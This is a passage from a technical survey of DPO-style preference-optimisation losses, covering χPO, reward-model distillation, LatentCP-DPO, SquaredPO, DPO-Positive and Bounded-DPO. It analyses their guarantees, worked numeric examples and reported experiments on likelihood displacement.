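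Huang and colleagues prove that adding a likelihood term does not fix DPO in this example, because the two candidate models give the chosen response the same probability. If the class also contained a model for the average of the two reward functions, that model would give the chosen response a probability of 83%, and DPO with the likelihood term would select it. The example shows that the likelihood term's guarantee depends on the "convex-like" condition from the previous section, which the two-model class does not meet. It is weak evidence about how often the term fails in practice, because real language models can express far more than two reward functions.

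The guarantee for χPO does without that condition. For any target policy π, with β tuned to it, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models, $V$ a limit on the differences between implicit rewards, and ≲ hides a constant factor. Only the target policy needs good coverage. Bounds for plain DPO depend on the worst-covered model in the whole class. Since nobody knows $C^\pi$ in advance, a developer who can't tune β to it gets a weaker bound, with $C^\pi$ in place of its square root.

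The proof assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the true reward. It also assumes that both responses in every pair come from the reference model, which is often untrue, as in NVIDIA's data for Nemotron-4. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 400 at $R=3$, so the bound is as impractical as the one for the likelihood term.

Huang and colleagues found large differences in small experiments. They trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds, and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline's.

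| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With ordinary settings and one epoch, χPO makes no clear difference. It helps when training goes on too long or β is very small, but even then its win rate fell by about 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. For the same β, χPO also had a lower KL divergence from the reference model. The chosen responses' probability was not reported for these runs, so the only direct evidence that χPO raises it is the four-response example.

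### Learning from a cautious reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, return to an explicit reward model. They first fit one to the comparisons, then train the language model so that its margin between two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ matches the difference in their scores:

$$L_{\text{distill}}=\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta\rho(y_1)+\beta\rho(y_2)\big]^2.$$

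If the training pairs cover every possible pair of responses, the model that minimises this loss is the best policy for the reward $r$. Full coverage fixes the level of the log-ratios because probabilities must sum to one. Real datasets cover almost none of the possible pairs, and the loss on the pairs they do cover depends only on the margin. If the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is zero in both state A and state B. Like IPO and NVIDIA's reward-aware training, distillation can limit displacement only because it stops changing the margin once the margin reaches its target.

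The pessimistic version allows for errors in the reward model. Its objective is the same game against an adversary as in the previous section, except that the adversary picks from a fixed set $S$ of plausible reward models and the reference model is the baseline.

Fisch and colleagues derive a rule for solving this. Each reward model has its own best policy, and the rule picks the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Apart from a constant, that divergence is the average negative log-likelihood, under $\pi$, of responses sampled from the reference model. So this form of pessimism brings back a likelihood term, but for the reference model's responses instead of the preferred ones. Regularized Preference Optimization gives the same term when its baseline responses come from the reference model.

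The rule holds only if $S$ contains the weighted averages of its members, because the proof swaps the max and the min. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and $S$ contains two reward models, one scoring them 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1. The reference model has a worst case of zero. The best policy for either reward model scores below zero when the other is right, but the rule has to pick one of these two policies. Adding the average of the two reward models to $S$ fixes this, because the average scores both responses equally and its best policy is the reference model.

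In practice they add the divergence, weighted by γ, to either the distillation loss or the DPO loss. To analyse the DPO version, they estimate the divergence from the training pairs, which puts a likelihood term on both the chosen and the rejected response. For a fixed chosen probability, the best margin is then finite and equals $\log(\beta/\gamma-1)$, or about 2.2 with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. The loss is also higher in state B than in state A by 20γ, or 0.2, because the two log-ratios sum to −20 in state B and 0 in state A.

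Their main experiment tested robustness to a misleading link between length and preference in the training data. They trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on 30,000 pairs of summaries, and varied the share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, supplied the labels and scored the results. When the training data favoured shorter summaries, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases did especially well, probably because the ensemble member that best matched the policy during training often had the opposite bias to the data.

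Plain DPO with the divergence added is the version closest to a likelihood anchor, but it brought no benefit over distillation. This suggests that most of the gain came from the reward models. On a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons without an added bias, the ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons against the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%. Against each other, the ensemble won 49.7% and DPO 46.9%, with the rest tied. The main results include reward and win rates but not the probability of the chosen responses.

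### Doubting the labels: LatentCP-DPO

A judge's label can also be misleading because the two responses are almost equally good or because the judge made a mistake. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of plausible preferences for each pair of responses and optimises against the worst of them. It builds these sets with conformal prediction, which turns a model's guesses into sets of answers with a known error rate.

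The method first trains a pilot model with DPO on part of the labelled data. It then scores each label in a second part, the calibration pairs, by how unlikely the label is under the pilot model, and finds a cut-off that all but a share γ of the scores fall below. For a new pair, the prediction set contains every outcome that scores below the cut-off, which may be one winner, both or neither. If the new pair is like the calibration pairs, the set contains the true outcome at least 1 − γ of the time.

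The next step converts the sets into plausible reward differences. The true outcome falls outside the set with an average probability of at most γ, so by Markov's inequality that probability exceeds $\varepsilon=\gamma/\alpha$ for at most a share α of pairs. The method therefore keeps every reward difference under which the true outcome would fall outside the set with probability at most ε. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the kept differences include the true one for at least a share 1 − α of pairs.

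The final model trains on new pairs without labels. It maximises the lowest expected log-likelihood over the plausible reward differences. When the prediction set contains only one winner, this worst case has a simple form in terms of the margin $m$ in that winner's favour:

$$\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\max(m,0).$$

For a positive margin this equals $(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$, the log-likelihood for a judge who gives the opposite answer with probability ε. If ε is below one half, the objective is highest where the model's preference probability, σ(m), equals 1 − ε. For example, with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.05, ε is 0.2 and the best margin is log 4, about 1.39. At β = 0.1, this margin is a gap of about 14 nats between the two log-ratios, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. When the prediction set contains both winners or neither, the best margin is zero.

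A finite best margin limits how long training pushes the two responses apart. But LatentCP-DPO uses the same implicit rewards as DPO, and its objective depends only on differences between them. The objective therefore has the same value in states A and B, and no term in it directly keeps the chosen response likely.

The guarantee concerns $J_\beta$, the value of the RLHF objective under the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

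$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{K\,C_{\text{comp}}}{2\beta}\left[\mathcal{E}+\Psi+\frac{d+\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples, $d$ the complexity of the model class, $\mathcal{E}$ the error from a class that cannot express the true reward, Ψ the cost of the prediction sets' uncertainty, and $K$ a constant that depends mainly on how large the rewards can be.

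The coefficient $C_{\text{comp}}$ measures how much reward errors on the compared responses can grow on other responses, in the worst case over all models in the class. χPO's guarantee, by contrast, needs coverage only for the target policy. In the previous section's three-response example, where no judge saw response c, a flexible class would make $C_{\text{comp}}$ infinite and the bound useless. LatentCP-DPO therefore guards against unreliable labels much more than against unseen responses.

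Nor does more data remove all of the error. Ψ is at least ε² however many unlabelled examples there are. Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for pairwise data with ε below one half. They construct a case in which, given an unlucky pilot dataset, the shortfall has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exceeding a constant times

$$\frac{d}{n}+(1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(\gamma+\frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}}\right),$$

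where $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of calibration examples. The part with γ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Their simulations with known rewards behaved the same way, with the shortfall decreasing at first and then levelling off above zero.

The main language-model experiment used Qwen3-8B and rankings of six responses to each prompt, with three training seeds and 3,000 test prompts. After training, each model was calibrated again and evaluated by how many of the 720 possible rankings it had to list to include the true one at a chosen rate. LatentCP-DPO's lists were 2.78% shorter on average than DPO's. It predicted which of two responses people preferred with 66.6% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for DPO. The model's uncertainty was therefore slightly more informative, but there was no visible gain in accuracy.

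The settings were α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, so ε was two thirds. With rankings, the model can still learn an order at this value, but with pairs the best margin would be zero for every example and the model would learn no preferences. The main results do not include the probability of the chosen responses.

### SquaredPO and the minimum of f

KL and χPO's combined penalty belong to a family called f-divergences. Each one comes from a function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and compares two distributions by

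$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective uses $f(t)=t\log t$. Replacing KL with a divergence based on another $f$, such as χPO's $\tfrac12(t-1)^2+t\log t$, gives a DPO-style loss in which a response's implicit reward is $\beta f'(t)$, where $t$ is its probability ratio. Pipano and colleagues show that $f$ does not have to be convex for this to work. If $f'$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, that limit must be minus infinity, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability.

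To resist displacement, they add a second condition, that the minimum of $f$ lies at $t=1$ or above. Their argument starts from the fact that applying the penalty to all responses leads to the same loss as applying it only to those in the dataset. The loss therefore does not distinguish a model that stays close to its reference everywhere from one that does so only on the compared responses.

Suppose the penalty covers only compared responses, and some uncompared response has at least as high a reward as any of them. Moving probability from a compared response to the uncompared one then loses no reward, and it lowers the penalty as long as the compared response's ratio is above the point where $f$ is smallest. At the optimum, therefore, no compared response has a ratio above that point.

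For KL, the derivative of $t\log t$ is $\log t+1$, which is zero at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, so the chosen response would lose at least 63% of its reference probability, or one nat of log-probability. For χPO the minimum is at 0.57. Pipano and colleagues chose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at 1, and called the loss SquaredPO. Under the same argument, the compared responses then no longer have to fall, but they still cannot rise above their reference probability.

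The condition has a more serious problem, which is that it depends on how one writes the divergence. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ changes nothing in $D_f$, because

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)=1-1=0.$$

Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to the function also leaves the loss unchanged, because it adds the same constant to both implicit rewards and the constant cancels in the margin. But it does move the function's minimum. For example, $t\log t-(t-1)$ gives the KL divergence just as $t\log t$ does, but its derivative is $\log t$, so its minimum is at 1. With this function, DPO has the same loss but passes the test it failed before. χPO also passes after the same subtraction, while SquaredPO fails if $t-1$ is added to its function, which moves the minimum from 1 to 0.57.

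The extra term matters only when the penalty covers some of the responses rather than all of them. Subtracting $t-1$ then rewards the model for keeping probability on the compared responses, so each way of writing $f$ describes a different restricted problem with the same loss. The loss permits displaced solutions in some of these problems, but the location of the minimum can't show which solution training will reach. Pipano and colleagues say they have proved their condition necessary but not sufficient for resisting displacement. However, it isn't a necessary condition on the loss itself, because DPO meets or fails it depending on how $f$ is written.

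### Why SquaredPO can still help

SquaredPO's effect must come from features of its loss that remain after this rewriting. The next table gives implicit rewards in the first section's two states at β = 0.1, computed without χPO's clipping.

| | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A: chosen (+5 nats) | 0.5 | 15.3 | 0.003 |
| State A: rejected (−5 nats) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −74 |
| State A: margin | 1 | 15.8 | 74 |
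| State B: chosen (−5 nats) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −74 |
| State B: rejected (−15 nats) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −4.9 million |
| State B: margin | 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 million |

SquaredPO does not favour state A, because its loss is practically zero in both states. However, the loss gets that low after only small changes in likelihood, because a response's implicit reward drops steeply as the response becomes less likely. At β = 0.01, the value in the experiments, a 5-nat fall in the rejected response's log-likelihood alone produces a margin of 7.4. DPO would need a gap of 742 nats for the same margin. SquaredPO also does little to make the chosen response much more likely, because the implicit reward peaks when the response is $e$ times as likely as under the reference model. Beyond that point, the loss pushes the likelihood back down. Both features keep the model near its reference, which probably explains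 the experimental results better than the location of the minimum does.

Pipano and colleagues did measure the chosen responses' log-ratios, which still fell under SquaredPO, but without the most extreme drops. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept falling in every later epoch, compared with 99.63% under DPO. For a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, the share was 1.64% under SquaredPO and 35.57% under DPO. They attribute this to the larger effective β of a falling response, which pulls it back towards the reference.

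On the summary data, χPO's win rate against the untrained model was 51.2% after one epoch, 48.9% after two and 48.3% after four. It fell much less than DPO's but was not as steady as SquaredPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO was almost level with DPO and SquaredPO after one epoch. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve SquaredPO's results. They did not report how χPO changed the probability of the chosen responses.

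They acknowledge several limits. They compared quality on only one model and one dataset, and the Qwen experiment measured only displacement. Every run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their theory describes the best solutions but not the path that training takes, and they tested only one function that meets both conditions, SquaredPO.

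## DPO-Positive: a penalty below the reference level

SquaredPO holds both responses in a pair near the reference model. DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) restrains only the chosen response, and only when it becomes less likely than under the reference model. Most papers shorten the name to DPOP, but Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses the same abbreviation for a penalty on the reference model's greedy response, which it generates by always taking the most likely next token.

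### The loss and its two regimes

Write $r_w=\beta\rho(y_w)$ and $r_l=\beta\rho(y_l)$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin before applying the logistic function:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m'), \qquad m' = r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,\,-r_w),$$

where λ is a positive constant. The chosen reward $r_w$ is negative exactly when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model, so the effective margin $m'$ takes one of two forms:

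$$m' = \begin{cases} r_w-r_l & \text{if } r_w\ge 0,\\ (1+\lambda)\,r_w-r_l & \text{if } r_w<0.\end{cases}$$

DPO-Positive is the same as DPO when the chosen response's log-probability is at or above the reference level. Below that level, training pushes the chosen log-probability up with weight $(1+\lambda)\beta\sigma(-m')$ and the rejected one down with weight $\beta\sigma(-m')$. This is the unequal weighting in Razin and colleagues' second proposition.

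The table shows the loss for the running example with β = 0.1 and λ = 5. The last column shows state B after training has lowered the probability of the rejected response much further.

| | State A | State B | State B, rejected lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio (nats) | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Rejected log-ratio (nats) | −5 | −15 | −40 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Effective margin | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
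| DPO loss | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.030 |
| DPO-Positive loss | 0.313 | 1.701 | 0.313 |
| Weight on chosen | 0.027 | 0.491 | 0.161 |
| Weight on rejected | 0.027 | 0.082 | 0.027 |

DPO-Positive does not change the loss in state A, but it raises the loss in state B from 0.313 to 1.701. In state B, the upward push on the chosen response is about 18 times as strong as in plain DPO. The downward push on the rejected response also triples, because the penalty sits inside the logistic function and lowers the effective margin. Pairs whose chosen response has fallen below its reference likelihood therefore count for more in a batch.

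### The loophole

In the last column, the chosen response is still 5 nats below the reference level, but the loss is back at 0.313 because lowering the rejected response's log-ratio from −15 to −40 offset the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages a fall below the reference level but does not prevent it.

Under DPO, a one-nat fall in the chosen response leaves the loss unchanged if the rejected response also falls by one nat. In the second regime of DPO-Positive with λ = 5, the rejected response has to fall by six nats instead. For state B to match state A's loss, the rejected response has to fall by another 25 nats, compared with 4.4 under the Iterative RPO loss with α = 1. A 25-nat fall is large but not implausible, since the rejected responses lost 26 nats on average in Mouiche and Bahi's short DPO run.

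Cho and colleagues' main criticism is that the DPO-Positive loss can still be low when the chosen response has become less likely. They map the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 (chosen) and 0.1 (rejected). The DPO-Positive loss is higher than DPO's when the chosen probability is below 0.4, but it still approaches its minimum wherever the rejected probability approaches zero, as long as the chosen probability isn't zero too. With λ = 5, halving the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged if the rejected probability falls by a factor of 64, from 0.1 to about 0.0016. They add that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen probability is close to zero.

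The last point matters little for long responses, whose probability is always close to zero. The penalty depends on the log-ratio, and in state B the loss has already risen more than fivefold although the typical token's probability has barely changed.

Cho and colleagues also note that the penalty doesn't involve the rejected response, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability still contains a factor of $1/\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Xiong and colleagues made the same argument about their maths agent, and it has the same weakness here.

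The main criticism is correct about the minimum of the loss, but a state with a low loss does no harm if training never reaches it. A defender can point out that, with the weights in the last column of the table, training still pushes the chosen response up six times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The penalty also starts to resist as soon as the chosen response falls.

### Why the chosen response tends to stop at the reference level

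The toy pair from the first section shows how this works. It has $\|g_w\|^2=4$ and $\|g_l\|^2=9$, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. We assume small steps and fixed gradients, and measure changes in units of $C$, the step size times $\beta\sigma(-m')$.

Training starts with the chosen response at the reference level. An ordinary DPO step lowers its log-probability by 1 and the rejected response's by 4, as before. Once the chosen response is below the reference level, its gradient has weight 6. The next step then raises its log-probability by 6 × 4 − 5 = 19, enough to reverse the drop from 19 ordinary steps, and raises the rejected response's by 6 × 5 − 9 = 21.

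Over a cycle of 20 steps, the chosen response ends where it began, at the reference level. The rejected response loses 19 × 4 − 21 = 55 units, or 2.75 per step, compared with 4 per step under DPO. The margin grows by 2.75 per step instead of 3, so keeping the chosen response at the reference level slows the learning of the preference only slightly.

Individual penalised steps raise the likelihood of the rejected response along with that of the chosen one, because their gradients overlap. The updates have the intended effect only on average over the cycle.

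λ has almost no effect on this average as long as $(1+\lambda)\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds the inner product of the two gradients. For the toy pair, this requires λ above 0.25, the same 1.25-to-1 threshold as in the section on Iterative RPO. The inner product cannot exceed the product of the gradients' lengths, so λ = 5 is enough whenever the rejected gradient is less than six times as long as the chosen one.

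This argument covers one pair at a time, but in a real dataset, updates for other pairs can push a chosen response down long after its own margin has become large. The loophole matters more in that case. Suppose the rejected log-ratio has reached −100 and the chosen one then slips to −5. The effective margin is 7, so $\sigma(-m')$ is about 0.0009 and the upward weight on the chosen response is about 0.0005. The likelihood term in Iterative RPO would give a 100-token response a constant weight of 0.01, about 18 times as large. DPO-Positive therefore protects a chosen response well while the model is still learning the pair, but hardly at all afterwards. A penalty added to the loss outside the logistic function would not fade.

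### The penalty never asks for more than the reference probability

Once the chosen response is more likely than it was under the reference model, only the DPO loss pushes its probability up, whereas a likelihood term would keep pushing it up until it reached 1.

This matters in the three-response example from the section on pessimism, where the judge preferred a to b and never saw c. If the model splits its probability evenly between a and c, the probability of a has risen from 0.45 to 0.5, so the penalty is zero and the model has the same DPO-Positive loss as one that always answers a. Even a model that answers c 80% of the time and a 20% has a loss of zero, because it never answers b. Adding a likelihood term would favor the model that always answers a over both of these.

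So the penalty guards against one symptom of overoptimization, a fall in the chosen response's probability, but not against responses that no judge compared becoming more likely. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, all the probability that the rejected response loses goes to other responses. As with displacement in general, this is most worrying where there are few good answers.

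The same restraint can be an advantage when the chosen text comes from another writer. A likelihood term can make the model copy unwanted features of that text, such as the characters' voices in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment. DPO-Positive penalizes the model only when the text's likelihood falls below its reference level, so the model copies less of the text, including the features the developer wants.

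### How the chosen probability moves in tests

Cho and colleagues first tested the loss on a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. They trained a small, randomly initialised network on one pair per prompt, leaving two responses unseen. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected probabilities both fell to zero. Under DPO-Positive, the rejected probability fell to zero and the chosen probability stayed level. On one prompt, the chosen probability ended almost exactly at its value under the reference model, and on some prompts unseen responses gained probability. These results agree with the arithmetic above.

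The second test used a real language model, Qwen 0.5B, with λ = 5 and β = 0.1. The model was trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 640 pairs, to make the dynamics easy to see. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell. Under DPO-Positive, the chosen log-probability rose modestly and the rejected one fell. DPO+NLL also raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one, but by much more, and the chosen probability approached 100%.

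The chosen responses became more likely here but stayed flat in the toy task, even though the penalty switches off at the reference level. Two things could explain the rise without the penalty pushing responses above that level. The curve is an average, so it must rise if the penalty holds the responses that would have fallen near their starting level while DPO raises others. A large step can also carry a response past the reference level, and the learning rate in this test was 50 to 100 times the one in the main experiments.

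Cho and colleagues report a KL divergence from the reference of 240 for DPO-Positive, 347 for DPO+NLL and 372 for DPO. The penalty cut the drift by about a third compared with DPO, which is useful, but 240 is still very large for a model they describe as closely aligned with its reference. Asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the DPO-Positive model wrote a readable but wrong answer, while the DPO and DPO+NLL models fell into repetition. This comparison used one prompt and one training run per method, so it illustrates the difference but is weak evidence for it.

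The training setup was also extreme, since few developers would train for 100 epochs and a model can memorise 640 pairs. An increase in the probability of responses the model has seen a hundred times is weak evidence of how the probability of similar responses to new prompts would change.

Other researchers have tested DPO-Positive without reporting the probability of the chosen responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* says that the method unconditionally increases the likelihood of responses. That is true of a supervised term, but DPO-Positive adds its extra push only below the reference level. In the paper's tests on Mistral and OLMo models, DPO-Positive's scores on AlpacaEval 2 stayed close to those of the starting model. The penalty may have kept the model from moving far, but without the probabilities this is a guess. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin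 Preferences Still Matter*, found DPO-Positive worse than plain DPO on the same benchmark.

### Choosing λ

Cho and colleagues used λ = 5, which they attribute to the method's inventors, and wrote the loss themselves because the training library TRL did not include it. When groups write their own implementations, they can easily end up with different losses under the same name, and the published formulas do differ.

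Cho and colleagues and Pang, Zhu and colleagues both multiply the penalty by β as well as λ, as in the formula above. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* leaves β out of the penalty and gives β = 0.05 and λ = 2.5. Read literally, its penalty is 2.5 for every nat by which the chosen response's log-probability falls below the reference model's. This corresponds to λ = 2.5/0.05 = 50 in the formula above.

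The next table shows the difference this makes. The last column gives the rejected log-ratio at which a model has the same loss as state A when the log-probability of its chosen response has fallen by 5 nats.

| | β | Weight on chosen relative to rejected, below the reference | Loss in state A | Loss in state B | Rejected log-ratio that cancels the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.313 | −15 |
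| Cho and colleagues, λ = 5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.313 | 1.701 | −40 |
| Bielik, if the code multiplies the penalty by β | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.474 | 0.758 | −27.5 |
| Bielik, as written | 0.05 | 51 | 0.474 | 12.0 | −265 |

If the code follows the written formula, the loophole is practically closed at this depth, because few training runs would lower a rejected response's log-probability by 265 nats. If the code includes β, the penalty is weaker than Cho and colleagues'. The Bielik team says its values follow recommendations for stabilising training, and a recommended λ would normally come with the first formula, so either reading is possible.

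A very large λ barely changes the average in the toy pair, but it makes the penalised steps very large. At λ = 50, a single penalised step raises the chosen log-probability by 199 units and the rejected one by 246, and it takes 199 ordinary steps to bring the chosen response back down. In practice the steps would be smaller, because optimisers rescale large gradients, but training would probably be less smooth. The few pairs whose chosen response is below the reference level could also dominate a batch. A small λ may not stop the chosen response from becoming less likely in pairs whose gradients overlap heavily, which are the ones most prone to displacement.

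Based on the toy arithmetic, a λ of a few units is a sensible starting point. The quantities to monitor are the share of chosen responses below the reference level and how far below it they are. If these responses keep becoming less likely, λ is too small. If they stay just below the reference level, a larger λ will achieve little.

The Bielik team had good reason to want some kind of anchor. It trained for more than three passes through its data (3,800 steps of 64 examples, on about 72,000 pairs), and in Pipano and colleagues' experiment plain DPO did most of its damage after the first pass. The team compared several methods, including DPO, before adopting DPO-Positive, but it did not publish the likelihood curves or a run with λ = 0.

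### Is the reference level the right threshold?

A penalty of this kind needs a level below which it acts, and the reference model's probability is convenient because DPO already computes it. Some evidence suggests that this level is also meaningful. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for a customer service agent that uses software tools. One improved the agent's results in airline, retail and banking tasks, another overfitted and its banking score fell to 0.01, and a third made the agent forget how to handle airline and retail tasks. A positive chosen reward, which means the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the reference model does, was a better guide to picking a model than the margin or the accuracy on preference pairs.

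This supports monitoring whether the chosen likelihood falls below the reference level, but only indirectly supports penalising the fall. A negative chosen reward may just be a sign that a run went too far, in which case a penalty would remove the warning without fixing the other problems. Shi and colleagues found that a slight fall in the chosen likelihood can improve chat models, which also counts against a strict floor at zero. A developer could start the penalty a few nats below the reference level, but would then have another setting to tune.

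The threshold also moves if a developer trains in several rounds and updates the reference model each time. If a chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats in the first round, its log-ratio starts the second round at zero, and the penalty then applies only if the log-probability falls below this lower level.

Finally, the penalty depends only on the response's total log-probability. A 100-token solution could gain 0.05 nats on each of 99 tokens and lose 4.95 nats on the token that states the answer. Its log-ratio and the penalty would then both be zero, even though the model had become about 140 times less likely to write the right answer at that point.

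## Bounded-DPO: a limit on the rejected response's influence

DPO-Positive penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability, but a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can still offset the penalty. Cho and colleagues designed Bounded-DPO to prevent this by limiting how much the loss can drop as the rejected response becomes less likely.

### The mixture in the loss

Bounded-DPO changes one quantity in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the trained model's probability of the rejected response, Bounded-DPO uses a weighted average of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

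$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

Here λ is the trained model's share of the mixture, a number between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with the λ in DPO-Positive. In terms of log-ratios, the margin becomes

$$m_B=\beta\,\Big[\rho(y_w)-\log\!\big(\lambda e^{\rho(y_l)}+1-\lambda\big)\Big],$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m_B)$ as before. However unlikely the rejected response becomes, the second logarithm cannot go below $\log(1-\lambda)$. With λ = 0.5 this is −0.69, so making the rejected response less likely can add at most 0.69 nats to the gap. DPO has no such limit.

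The table applies this to the running example with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The last column shows state B after the rejected response's probability falls further, the case in which DPO-Positive failed.

| | Start | State A | State B | State B, rejected lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio (nats) | 0 | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Rejected log-ratio (nats) | 0 | −5 | −15 | −40 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.030 |
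| Bounded-DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.449 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Weight on chosen | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Weight on rejected | 0.025 | 0.0002 | about 0 | about 0 |

State B now has a higher loss than the untrained model, and lowering the rejected response's log-ratio from −15 to −40 makes no difference. The loss falls to 0.313, the value DPO assigns to both states, only if the chosen response's log-ratio rises to at least 9.3 nats.

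### The floor for a single pair

Cho and colleagues prove that for a single pair the chosen response keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its reference probability. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so $m_B$ is zero. The loss falls as $m_B$ rises, so if the loss never exceeds its starting value, $m_B$ never goes below zero. Therefore

$$\rho(y_w)\;\ge\;\log\!\big(\lambda e^{\rho(y_l)}+1-\lambda\big)\;\ge\;\log(1-\lambda),$$

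and taking exponentials gives $\pi(y_w\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$.

With λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability. In the running example, its log-probability cannot drop below −100.69, so the model cannot reach state B. The same argument applied to DPO gives only $\rho(y_w)\ge\rho(y_l)$, a lower bound that falls with the rejected response's probability.

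They also prove that the loss on a single pair is lowest only when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected response has probability 0. In the three-response example from the section on pessimism, Bounded-DPO, like a likelihood term, therefore gives a lower loss to the model that always answers a than to the one that splits its answers between a and c.

### Many pairs

Both results apply to a dataset with one pair, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. Real training lowers the average loss over many pairs, and that average can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

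With two pairs, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the first pair's loss drops to about 0.045 if its chosen response gains 30 nats. The second pair's loss could then rise to 1.34 before the average exceeded 0.693, which would allow its chosen response to fall to 11 nats below the reference level. Each additional pair lowers the guaranteed floor by roughly another 7 nats, so the guarantee is useless for a dataset of 60,000 pairs.

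This can happen because the pairs share parameters, so an update that helps one pair can hurt another. Training also computes each step from a small batch, and a step that lowers the loss on that batch may raise it on other pairs.

The inequality still holds for each pair at any point in training, regardless of how the model reached that point. If a pair's Bounded-DPO loss is at or below 0.693, its chosen response has at least half its reference probability. A developer can therefore count the pairs with a loss above 0.693 to get an upper limit on how many chosen responses have fallen below half.

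### How the two pushes change

Cho and colleagues emphasise that the factor $1/\pi(y_l\mid x)$ in DPO's derivative becomes $\lambda/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)$, which stays finite. For long responses this is a technicality, because a rejected response with a reference log-probability of −100 still gives a limit of about $e^{100}$. What matters more is the weight on the gradient of the log-probability. Training pushes the two responses with weights

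$$\text{chosen: }\beta\sigma(-m_B),\qquad \text{rejected: }s\,\beta\sigma(-m_B),\qquad s=\frac{\lambda\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The fraction $s$ starts at λ and shrinks toward zero as the rejected response becomes less likely. With λ = 0.5, the push on the chosen response is already twice as strong as the push on the rejected one at the first step.

In the toy pair from the first section ($\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$, inner product 5), the chosen response's probability rises whenever $s$ is below 0.8, and the rejected response's probability falls only while $s$ is above 5/9. At λ = 0.5, the first step therefore raises both. The rejected response settles at about 25% above its reference probability, while the chosen response's probability keeps rising. At λ = 0.9, the chosen response's log-probability dips by less than 0.1 nats and then recovers, while the rejected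 response's settles about 2 nats below its reference level. Real gradients change during training, so these levels are only illustrative, but they suggest that Bounded-DPO learns a preference largely by making the chosen response more likely.

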